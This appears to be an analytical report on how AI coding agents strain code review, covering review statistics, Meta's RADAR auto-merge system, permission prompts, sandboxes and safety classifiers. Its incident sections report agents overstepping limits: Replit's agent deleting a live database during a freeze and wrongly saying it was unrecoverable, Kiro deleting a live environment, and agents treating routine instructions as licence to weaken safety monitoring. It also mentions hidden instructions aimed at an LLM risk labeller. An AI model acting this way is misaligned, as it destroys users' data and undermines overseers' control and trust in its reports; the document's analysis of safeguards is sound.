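In the projects where the researchers had pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' pull requests went unreviewed, compared with 35% of people's. Agents' work was therefore slightly more likely to be reviewed in those projects, although the previous finding on its own suggests that maintainers rarely check what agents submit.

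| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests, all popular projects | Agents' pull requests, projects with both | People's pull requests, projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| AI and people | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |

The 61% is so high because it includes projects with no human pull requests for comparison, where about 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. These may be projects run by one or two people, where few changes get comments, whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

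In projects with both agent and human pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of other people's. However, people reviewed only 5.7% of agents' pull requests without any AI involvement, compared with 16.5% of other people's.

Agents' and human pull requests probably differed more in how thoroughly people reviewed them than in whether people reviewed them. On agents' pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. People wrote about 43 other comments per 100 agents' pull requests and 74 per 100 human ones, not counting commands to other automated tools. However, an instruction to an agent can also come from careful reading. A maintainer who tells an agent to fix a rounding error has found a fault, but Duma and colleagues would usually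 classify that comment as steering the agent. Many of the remaining comments, such as "thanks", involved no checking.

The study also counts only comments, so it treats a silent approval the same as no review. By that measure, human coverage at the company with the doubling goal would have been 39% before the goal, not 89%. In the public projects, where the figure was 30%, people may therefore have read many changes without commenting, or approved many without reading them.

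Duma and colleagues found that people were about as likely to comment on an agent's change as on a person's. The study did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, and agents may have received simpler jobs. It also did not follow the same projects over time, so it cannot show whether people commented on fewer changes of both kinds than they used to.

### What reviewers say about the load

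Activity records can't show whether reviewers chose to read less closely or ran out of time. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers by interviewing 24 developers at a large multinational software company and then surveying 2,590 in July and August 2026.

At this company, 56% of respondents said it had become harder to keep up with reviews since AI-assisted coding began, and 22% said it had become easier. 47% said it had become more common for them to review less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said it had become less common. Respondents reported no clear change in how often pull requests they wanted to review were merged before they had done so.

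Their answers suggest some reasons. About 60% said they saw overly large pull requests more often, while 13% saw them less often. More respondents felt increased pressure to review quickly than felt reduced pressure. One interviewee said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

Reviewers used to save time by reading a careful colleague's code more quickly than a beginner's, but now they often can't tell how closely a colleague has checked code that an AI tool wrote. One interviewee now gives every pull request the scrutiny that an intern's work would need. Reviewers who do this lower $\mu$ in the queue formula just as $\lambda$ is rising.

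Some aspects of review improved. Respondents less often found pull request descriptions missing the context they needed, perhaps because AI tools write fuller descriptions. And 71% said their reviews had shifted towards broader questions, such as a change's design and purpose. If AI tools already deal with small mistakes, reviewers may write fewer but more useful comments, in which case judging depth by the number of comments would make reviews look shallower than they are.

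Using AI to review did not clearly help people keep up with the volume of changes. Of the respondents, 82% had used AI for reviewing, and most of those asked thought it had made their reviews better and faster. But people who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who didn't. The most likely explanation is that developers with the most to review turned to AI first, so the result doesn't show that AI review fails to save time. Only about 9% of the people invited took part in the survey, and those who were struggling may have been more willing to answer.

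*Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 practitioners from more than one company, and 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. The researchers did not try to recruit a representative sample, so the share among all developers could differ.

About 65% of the respondents said a vague AI-generated description made them more likely to postpone or skip an AI-authored pull request. Half said the same of very large pull requests, and half said it of behaviour changes without tests. Two thirds wanted the automated tests to pass before they started reviewing, and 13% now leave AI-authored pull requests until last. In open-source projects, where nobody has to review a stranger's work, these decisions could lower review coverage without any change in policy. They might also use reviewers' time better, if the pull requests that reviewers skip are mostly ones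 the project would have rejected.

The strongest claim that review is the bottleneck comes from a LeadDev survey, which Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*. Of the 377 respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest constraint on delivering software. More said that review cycles had slowed since they adopted AI (38%) than said they had sped up (25%). CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, can sell more AI reviews if companies believe they lack human reviewers. Still, the result is consistent with evidence from a less commercial source. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that much of AI's productivity gain disappears between writing and releasing code, and attributes this to human bottlenecks, though not to review alone.

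The LeadDev survey also shows that teams can review most AI-generated code without reviewing it in depth. In that survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. But 58% said they understood the intent of such code without understanding every detail, and another 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. An earlier LeadDev survey found that 57% of organisations require a person to review all AI-generated code. A reviewer could often satisfy that rule by approving a change without comment.

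Nearly half of the respondents (47%) said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. An agent can miss the same faults in review that it missed when writing the code. Few organisations would know if this let more faults through, because only 22% of respondents said theirs tracked defects that reach production. More respondents (30%) said their organisations tracked how much AI they used.

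## Letting low-risk changes through without human review

When reviewers have too many changes to read, the ones they skip or skim may depend on who is busy that day. Some companies instead decide in advance which changes can merge without waiting for a person. Meta's system for this, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), has merged more than 331,000 changes. Meta reports that changes that go through RADAR cause production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause incidents, so this comparison doesn't show how many incidents human review would have prevented.

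### Risk scores and code freezes

RADAR relies on a risk score that Meta first used to relax its code freezes, which covered busy periods such as Black Friday and times when few engineers were available to repair an outage. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes how these freezes became more selective. Early freezes blocked even harmless changes to internal tools. Meta then asked an expert in each area to list the code most likely to cause an incident. On past data, blocking changes to the listed code would have held back 27% of changes and caught 38% of incidents. Blocking 27% of changes at random would have caught about 27% of incidents, so the lists were only a modest improvement.

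A statistical model did much better and would have caught 61% of incidents while holding back the same share of changes (27%). Its strongest predictors were whether an earlier change to the same files had caused an incident, whether the code belonged to a core service, and how many lines were changed.

In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained a language model for the same job on past changes labelled by whether they had caused an incident. The model processes the code itself, so it can distinguish a dangerous edit from a new comment in the same file. They compared it with a statistical model on about 181,000 changes, 0.17% of which had caused an incident.

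| Share of changes flagged as riskiest | Incidents caught by the statistical model | Incidents caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Flagging the riskiest tenth of changes would have stopped 129 incidents but held back about 18,100 changes, more than 99% of them harmless. The score is better at finding safe changes, since the safest half contained only 11.5% of the incidents.

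During the winter freeze of 2023, Meta's statistical model held back 16% of changes, though engineers could merge some of those by giving a reason. Engineers merged 42% more changes than in the previous winter, and incidents fell by 52%. Incidents per change therefore fell by about two thirds, although other differences between the two winters may have contributed. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) describes a partner event in 2024 during which engineers merged over 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with "minimal production impact". By then, Meta had 19 uses for its risk tools.

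During a freeze, the score determined when a change could merge, and a colleague normally reviewed the change too. RADAR uses the score to help decide whether a change needs a colleague's review. The results from the freezes provide little evidence of how well that works.

Amazon's Prime Video, which blocks all deployments during live events, may also start blocking only those that a risk model flags. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that on data from 2024, the model flagged 79% of the risky changes and would have let the rest through. Of the changes it flagged, 93% were risky. The researchers had not yet tried it during a live event.

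### How RADAR decides what can merge

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR as a series of checks. A change that fails any of them goes to a human reviewer.

RADAR first sorts changes by who or what wrote them. Some come from people, who may have used AI tools. Others come from codemods, programs that make the same kind of edit in many places, such as replacing an outdated function. A codemod can follow fixed rules or use a language model to write each edit. The rest come from RACER, a coding agent that works from "runbooks", prompts prepared for specific chores such as deleting unused code.

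Each source of changes has its own eligibility rules. Meta vets a fixed-rule codemod once, and its changes then skip both the risk score and the AI reviewer. A RACER runbook must have had no incidents, few reverts, and few rejections by human reviewers over the previous 60 days, with enough merged changes to make that record meaningful. Each runbook also has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes, which limits the damage if it starts producing faulty code. Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. It also excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", to keep people involved in changes to the testing system.

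A person's change is eligible only if the author has a suitable job, such as software engineer or data scientist, or has committed more than ten changes in the past year. Engineering interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. The author must also have an on-call rotation, so that someone is responsible for dealing with problems. RADAR excludes drafts, changes that a reviewer has already rejected, and changes that contain blocklisted phrases or file types.

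RADAR leaves some code to human reviewers, no matter where the code came from. This includes open-source code, code that requires additional reviews, and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on companies' financial reporting.

RADAR next ranks changes by risk score and accepts only those below a threshold, which is stricter for changes from people than for those from automated sources.

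| Source of the change | Score needed | Does an AI reviewer read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule codemod | None | No |
| RACER runbook with a strong safety record | Safest 50% | Yes |
| Other runbooks and AI sources | Safest 20% | Yes |
| Person | Safest 5% | Yes |

These settings are typical, but each organisation within Meta can choose its own. One has loosened the threshold for automated sources so much that the score has practically no effect, and it relies on the AI reviewer instead.

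The AI reviewer classifies each edit in a change as safe or risky. Safe edits include formatting, comments, extra logging and the removal of unused code. Risky ones include possible bugs, security weaknesses and large structural changes. The reviewer approves a change only if it finds every edit safe and rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. RADAR also requires acceptable results from automated tests and similar checks.

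If an automated change passes, it merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. If a person wrote the change, they can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it later. RADAR then applies stricter criteria to decide whether this later review is necessary. Authors can always wait for a human reviewer instead.

Under rules like these, the online shop's discount rule would probably go to a colleague for review, because it changes how a core service calculates prices. A change that deletes the code for last year's Christmas banner might merge without human review.

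*Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) notes that the Apache project was an early user of "commit-then-review", in which changes are reviewed after they are committed, though most projects have since returned to reviewing first. The study's researchers had seen developers, especially experienced ones, get frustrated at waiting hours or days for approval of a one-line formatting fix.

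### What Meta reports

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. At its busiest, it reviewed about 25,000 a day. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes.

Both rates appear to count all 535,290 reviewed changes, including the 203,570 that RADAR did not merge. Some of those may have merged after human review, and others may never have merged. A change that never merges can't be reverted or cause an incident, so including it lowers both rates. In the extreme case where none of them merged, the revert rate per merged change would be about 54% of the rate elsewhere instead of 33%, and the incident rate would be about 1/31 of the rate elsewhere instead of 1/50.

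Median review time was 35% lower for RADAR's changes than for human-reviewed ones. Adams and colleagues also report a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from publishing a change to closing it, which can't be literal because a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, which would make RADAR's time about 77% shorter, or that they took 3.3 times as long, which would make it about 70% shorter. Simple changes would probably have had quicker reviews anyway, so the whole difference can't be attributed to RADAR.

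Meta also loosened one of RADAR's risk thresholds, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. RADAR then approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues don't give the earlier rate, so the size of the increase is unknown. They conclude that the looser threshold did not make RADAR less safe, but their incident and revert rates combine changes from before and after the switch.

A combined rate for the periods before and after the switch could hide a large increase. Suppose RADAR handled 400,000 changes before the switch, with 2 incidents per 100,000, and 135,000 afterwards, with 6 per 100,000. The rate would have tripled, but the combined rate would be only 3 per 100,000. That would still be less than a fiftieth of Meta's usual rate, about 200 per 100,000 on Liu and colleagues' figures.

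### Why the ratios don't measure the effect of removing review

Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose a company merges 100,000 human-reviewed changes, and 100 of them cause incidents. The 10,000 flagged changes cause 60 incidents, a rate of 0.6%. The other 90,000 cause 40, or 0.044%. The flagged changes are more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident, even though both groups had the same kind of review.

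The gap is still almost sevenfold if 60% is replaced with the 42.3% that Abreu and colleagues measured. RADAR selects much more strictly than this. It often accepts only the safest 5% or 20% of changes, excludes sensitive code, and uses an AI reviewer to look for edits that are unlikely to break anything. Together, these rules could plausibly produce a fiftyfold gap even if the change in review had no effect.

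The ratio would look excellent even if removing review had done harm. Suppose RADAR's changes would have caused incidents at a hundredth of the usual rate with human review, and removing review doubled their rate. Meta would still report a fiftieth of the usual rate.

The same problem can make review look harmful. In Mockus and colleagues' model, changes with more reviewers were more likely to cause incidents. They attribute this to engineers sensing which changes are dangerous and asking more people to review them. They decided they could not deploy a model whose results appeared to give developers a reason to cut reviews or testing.

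Meta's figures suggest a limit to how much harm RADAR could have done. At a fiftieth of two incidents per thousand changes, 535,290 changes would cause about 21 recorded incidents, so removing human review would have added no more than that, even if reviewers would have prevented every one. This is a rough estimate because Adams and colleagues don't report the number of incidents or how serious they were, and it leaves out faults that never became incidents.

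According to a footnote, experts examined every incident and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This most likely means the experts thought a human reviewer would not have caught any of the faults. Their judgement is more relevant than the ratios because it concerns what would have happened with review. Faults usually look easier to spot in hindsight, so the experts were more likely to overestimate than underestimate what a reviewer would catch. But the footnote doesn't explain how they made these judgements, and they worked for the company whose system they were judging.

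### A trial that would settle the question

Meta could measure the effect of human review by randomly assigning changes that pass all of RADAR's checks either to merge without it or to wait for a colleague's review. Each change should be assigned after its author submits it, so that authors don't take more care with changes they know a colleague will review. Researchers would compare incidents, reverts and later repairs in the two groups. They should count every change in its assigned group, even if the colleague approves it without reading it, because hasty approval is part of how human review works in practice. Whoever traces an incident to its cause should not know which group the change was in.

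Because incidents are rare, the trial would have to be large. If RADAR's changes cause 4 incidents per 100,000 with review, the trial would need about 590,000 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. At RADAR's busiest rate, with 62% of changes passing, that would take about 11 weeks, but people would have to review 590,000 changes that they currently skip. A trial that counted reverts could be much smaller. If 0.4% of changes were reverted with review, about 6,000 changes in each group would be enough to detect a doubling of the revert rate.

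Meta has already run a similar trial, described in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues. Over five weeks, Meta used ID numbers to randomly assign the riskiest 5% of changes, 15,794 in all, to two groups. Half had the usual review. The other half also had an extra, recommended reviewer, and engineers who tried to merge without resolving the warning saw a message that they could bypass by giving a reason.

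The extra attention led to 6% more comments and 13% more abandoned changes. Almost 10% more changes had a final version below the high-risk threshold. The time from publishing a change to merging it rose by only 0.45%. These results suggest reviews became more thorough, but Paraspatki and colleagues don't report whether the changes caused fewer incidents. A lower risk score is weak evidence of fewer incidents, because an author might lower the score without removing the fault.

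This trial may have been large enough to measure incidents directly. In Abreu and colleagues' data, about 0.9% of the riskiest 5% of changes caused an incident. At that rate, each half of the trial would have had about 70 incidents, enough to detect a reduction of a little over 40%.

If reviewers spend less time on safe changes, they may read dangerous ones more carefully. A trial that assigns individual changes to be reviewed or to skip review would still miss this benefit, because both groups would gain equally. To measure it, Meta would have to assign whole teams, with some using RADAR and others reviewing everything.

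Meta could also use its deferred reviews, without a new trial, to estimate how many faults a review before the merge might have caught. It could count the faults that colleagues find when they read changes after the merge. That count would probably be too low, because people may read less carefully once the code is live.

### Similar schemes at other companies

Companies disagree about which changes are low-risk. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, uses a language model to label each change (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026, *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*). It treats styling, documentation, tests and refactoring as low-risk, and authentication, payments and security as high-risk. Zalando, an online fashion retailer, based its rules on its own past incidents (Ocytko, 2026, *Agentic Engineering at Zalando*). Its system rates a typing error that breaks a configuration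 file as high-risk. By contrast, Camunda's *Monorepo DevOps Team Processes* lists configuration changes among those that need only an AI review.

Companies also disagree about how much a change's size should matter. Ona, which sells AI coding and review tools, sends any change of 1,000 lines or more to a person (Stark, 2026, *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*). The backup company Rewind mostly ignores size. North (2026) points out in *Review is the bottleneck now* that a twelve-line database change can lock a huge table and stop the whole service, while 3,000 lines of automatically generated code may be harmless. At Customer.io, good tests can raise confidence in a complex change but don't make it count as simple, according to *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*.

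Fixed rules can exempt some changes from human review without a language model. Chromium's *Mandatory Code-Review and Native OWNERS* describes a bot that approves changes only when a program can show that they are harmless, for example because they affect only folders with no code. The bot also approves existing changes that are copied exactly onto release versions of the browser. Rules like these are easier to check than a model's judgement, but they exempt fewer changes.

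The customer-support company Intercom set out to double its productivity in twelve months, so it may be the company that He and colleagues studied. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes an AI reviewer that rejects large changes and uses separate agents for tasks such as checking the logic or looking for safety problems.

| Company and source | Share approved without human review | Speed | Failures |
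|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, Phamous and colleagues | 58%, in one codebase | Median of 0.5 hours to merge, against 2.3 for reviewed changes | 0 reverts in 671, against 2 in 513 reviewed low-risk changes |
| Rewind, North | About 40% | Not reported | No linked reverts or incidents after about a week of live use |
| Zalando, Ocytko | 33% | Lead time 20–40% shorter than for all changes | Not reported |
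| Intercom, Intercom | Over 19% | Approval 6–16 times as fast at the 75th percentile in a pilot | 0 reverts in a pilot of just over 100 |
| Ona, Stark | Not reported | Median lead time down from 4.1 hours to 1.1 | Not reported |

Vercel's comparison is the most useful because both groups contain only changes that its model had labelled low-risk. However, developers chose whether to ask for a review. They may have asked when they were less sure of their code, which would make the reviewed group riskier.

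There were also too few reverts to show that review made no difference. With 0 reverts in one group and 2 in the other, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the revert rates runs from zero to about four, so skipping review could have prevented reverts altogether or quadrupled them. If Vercel instead randomly assigned the roughly 230 changes that skip review each week to be reviewed or not, it would need about a year to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the revert rate.

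Phamous and colleagues call mandatory review "theater" because 52% of the approvals they examined had no comment. But a reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, and the 52% figure doesn't show what reviewers caught in the other 48%. A more relevant figure is that reviewers formally requested changes on only 0.9% of low-risk pull requests. If that rate held for the 671 that skipped review, reviewers would have requested changes on about six of them.

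Vercel's reviewers also had more time for high-risk changes. The wait for a first review of a large high-risk change fell from 24.7 hours to 9, and the share of reviews of high-risk changes that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Other differences between the two periods may explain part of these shifts, but a trial on individual changes would miss this benefit. More attention did not always help, since the only rollback linked to an incident during the experiment followed a change that the model had labelled high-risk and a person had approved.

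If a language model decides which changes skip review, attackers could also hide instructions in the code to make it label a change low-risk. Vercel removes invisible characters before the model reads a change, limits the model's output to one of two labels, and never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors. These safeguards don't stop the model from misclassifying changes when there is no attack. In Vercel's own measurements, it failed to label about 8% of security changes as high-risk.

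Intercom's evidence is weaker than it first appears. Its pilot had no reverts, but it covered only about 100 changes, so the true revert rate could be as high as about 3%. Intercom also reports that 0.53% of AI-authored backend changes were reverted, compared with 5.39% of human-authored ones, but these figures compare authors rather than reviewers. AI agents were involved in over 93% of the company's pull requests, so the few that people still write alone may be unusually difficult.

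At Rewind, people agreed with about 99% of the AI's approvals when they reviewed the same changes. Many of those changes only updated a program to use a newer version of one of Rewind's own libraries, which had already been tested. North expects the share of automatic approvals to fall as the system covers more original code. Human agreement is also a poor test of accuracy if people approve simple changes without reading them closely.

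The results from Zalando and Ona cover only speed. Zalando compares its low-risk changes with all changes, so some of the 20–40% gain probably comes from low-risk changes being simpler. Ona compares four weeks before and after the switch, but at the same time it changed how it assigned reviewers.

At both companies, engineers also began to write changes differently so that more would qualify. At Zalando, an engineer might first submit a low-risk change that leaves the old data fields in place, then remove them in a separate change that needs human approval. This can make each release safer, but it turns one pull request into two. Ona's engineers merged about three times as many pull requests after the switch, but Stark notes that they had moved towards smaller ones, so the amount of finished work probably grew less than threefold.

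## Asking a person to approve what a coding agent does

Rules like Meta's and Vercel's determine whether a person reads a finished change, while permission prompts appear when a coding agent is still working. Users approve nearly all of these prompts, and in a test by Anthropic, users stopped only about one in seven dangerous commands. Limits on what the agent can access work even when nobody is paying attention.

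### How a permission prompt works

Suppose the online shop's programmer asks an agent to find out why £30 orders get the discount. The agent reads the checkout code, which usually needs no permission. When it then tries to run a command on the programmer's machine, the tool pauses, shows the command and waits for the programmer to allow or refuse it. This can happen dozens of times in an afternoon.

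Coding tools differ in when they ask for approval. Claude Code originally asked by default before every file edit and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), though Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) mentions a few exceptions, such as a command that only displays a file. OpenAI's Codex works freely inside a boundary and asks when it needs to cross it, for example to reach a network. According to OpenAI, the user can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the whole session.

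A person who refuses a harmful command prevents the damage, whereas a reviewer of the finished change can only discover it. However, the person approving commands sees them one at a time, often in the middle of other work. Approving a command without reading it is much like approving a pull request without comment, except that the command runs immediately.

### Alternatives to asking every time

A standing rule approves a kind of action in advance, such as running tests. Narrower rules are safer, because a rule that allows any command would also let the agent wipe the disk. Claude Code suspends rules known to be this broad when a user turns on its automatic approval, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

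A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files the agent can change and which servers it can contact. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent edit files in the project folder but blocks changes elsewhere. It cut permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. But each new capability needs configuring, and some tasks can't be done without outside access.

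Another option is a classifier, an AI model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. In Claude Code's auto mode, reading files and editing them inside the project needs no approval, because version control records the edits. Most other actions go to the classifier, which has more than 20 default rules against actions such as irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside and deploying to production. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent must stop and ask the user.

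OpenAI's version, Auto-review, sends a request to a second agent when Codex would otherwise have stopped for a person. OpenAI says this changes the reviewer but not the sandbox's limits. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A person would therefore have had 3 requests to answer instead of 720. This 240-fold reduction is close to the roughly 200-fold reduction OpenAI gives for Codex sessions.

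A company can give the agent read-only access to live data. An agent investigating the discount fault needs to look at orders but not change them. If its account were read-only, the database would refuse a deletion even if the programmer had approved it. Anthropic considers such an agent suitable for far wider use than one that can write to production. The agent could still expose customers' details, so the company would also need to limit where the agent can send data.

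### Whether people read what they approve

Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, where people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. But we can't infer fatigue from the approval rate alone. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A programmer who refuses exactly those 20 has the same 98% approval rate as one who refuses 20 at random and probably lets through at least 19 of the dangerous ones.

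The Codex snapshot also shows why a high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue. The reviewing agent isn't subject to fatigue, yet it approved 99% of requests. Most requests from a coding agent are probably safe, so any sensible reviewer would approve most of them.

Better evidence would come from mixing known dangerous commands into ordinary work and counting how many of them people refuse. Anthropic ran such a test before making auto mode the default on most plans, a change it announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The software site Hyrax reports that testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). People caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate stayed the same.

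Late in a session, users in ordinary work were approving 97% of prompts. Someone who refused 3% of prompts at random would catch about 3% of the dangerous ones, so testers at that stage may have done little better than chance. But fatigue can't be the main reason for the misses, because people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts. A sandbox that removed most of the prompts might keep people closer to catching 17% of dangerous commands, which is still poor.

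The test doesn't show whether people failed to read the commands or read them and didn't see the danger. Researchers could distinguish the two by recording how long each tester looked at a command and asking afterwards what it would have done. The decline over a session suggests that attention matters, since people don't forget what commands do that quickly. Some of the decline could also be a selection effect, if the people who got through 50 prompts were those who clicked fastest.

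Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of plans, the outlines an agent presents before it starts work, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve prompts by reflex. That is plausible, but a plan also gives users more to disagree with than a prompt does. A programmer might reject a safe plan because it would make a fix in the wrong part of the code.

Many users eventually stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

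The interruption rate is weak evidence that watching an agent replaces approving its actions. People most often interrupted Claude to supply technical context or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). A deletion may finish before anyone can stop it. People who keep using a tool for 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start.

The same research suggests that tools could ask for approval much less often. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, for software and other work, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a tool that asked only about irreversible actions would show 8 prompts per 1,000 actions. However, the tool would have to recognise those actions reliably, and the 0.8% is Claude's estimate.

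### How reliable the classifier is

The classifier's catch rate depends heavily on the test. In March 2026, Anthropic published results for 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted and 1,000 invented attempts to send data to outsiders. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous instructions.

| Test | Dangerous actions | Stopped by auto mode | Stopped by people |
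|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases, Anthropic | 52 | 83% | Not measured |
| Invented data leaks, Anthropic | 1,000 | 94.3% | Not measured |
| Dangerous commands, reported by Hyrax | 1,053 | 89% | 13.6% |
| Ambiguous instructions, reported by BestHub | 142 | 19% | Not measured |

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for actions of that kind could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found these cases because an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may miss those more often.

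An AI model did much of the labelling in the independent test, with some human checks. The test is also harsher than ordinary use, since more than half of its 253 actions were dangerous and the instructions left unclear what the user had agreed to. But unclear instructions are common in real work, and they seem to be the classifier's main weakness. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had made the same mistake, taking routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

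In Anthropic's data, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, or about 40 in 10,000. Even so, if 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous and it caught 83% of them, only about one block in six would be correct. But a wrong block causes developers little trouble, because the agent usually tries another approach.

Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had turned off prompts, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every request carefully. Its August test suggests that few people do. If people and the classifier missed commands independently, asking a person about everything the classifier allowed would cut the share missed from 11% to about 9.5% (0.11 × 0.864), a small gain for so many prompts. For high-stakes systems, where Anthropic says the classifier can't replace careful human review, a company would do better to limit the agent's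 access and have people judge the few requests that remain.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build apps by describing them. He had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without his approval. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

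Meta's systems stopped engineers from merging during code freezes. Lemkin's agent could still delete the database during his freeze, so the freeze worked only as long as the agent followed instructions. Reviewing the app's code wouldn't have helped, because the damage came from a command the agent ran. The agent later said it had panicked, but a language model's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence of the cause.

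The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the claim. Someone answering a permission prompt has a similar problem if they can rely only on the agent's description.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. With separate databases, an agent working on the development copy can't delete live records, even if it ignores its instructions and the user isn't watching.

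### The AWS outage involving Kiro

Amazon and the press disagree about a failure at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, in December 2025. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system used by customers. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers had not needed the usual approval from a second person.

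Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", rather than AI. It says the interruption was brief, affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes how the two sides also disagreed about AI's part in outages at Amazon's online shop in March 2026.

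The two accounts of the December outage largely agree that someone could make a destructive change to a live system without a colleague's approval, but they disagree about whether the agent made the failure more likely. Amazon argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The permissions would have allowed that, but an engineer working by hand might not have chosen to delete the whole environment. To settle this, Amazon would need to compare how often agents and people with the same access cause such failures, and its statement contains no such figures.

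Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Decoder argues that this is hard to reconcile with blaming user error, but a second approver can catch a person's mistake as well as an agent's. Unlike the engineer running the agent, that approver hasn't already decided to trust it. The safeguard will probably work best if requests are rare, because colleagues who approve access many times a day may start approving requests without checking them too.

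## What incident reports show about missing or failed checks

An incident can prove that a kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is. The deletion at Replit proved that a coding agent can wipe a live database after its user told it to change nothing. We can't infer from it how many other agents had the same access and did no harm.

Incident reports are easy to misread as evidence about review because they cover only the faults that got through. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes. Colleagues review 900 of them, and 9 of those (1%) cause incidents. Nobody reviews the other 100, and 3 of those (3%) cause incidents. The unreviewed changes were three times as likely to fail, but someone who read only the 12 incident reports would see that 9 of the faulty changes had passed review and might conclude that review doesn't work. Reports about AI-written code can mislead in the same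 way. If AI writes 75% of a company's changes and they are as risky as people's, AI will also have written about 75% of the changes that cause outages.

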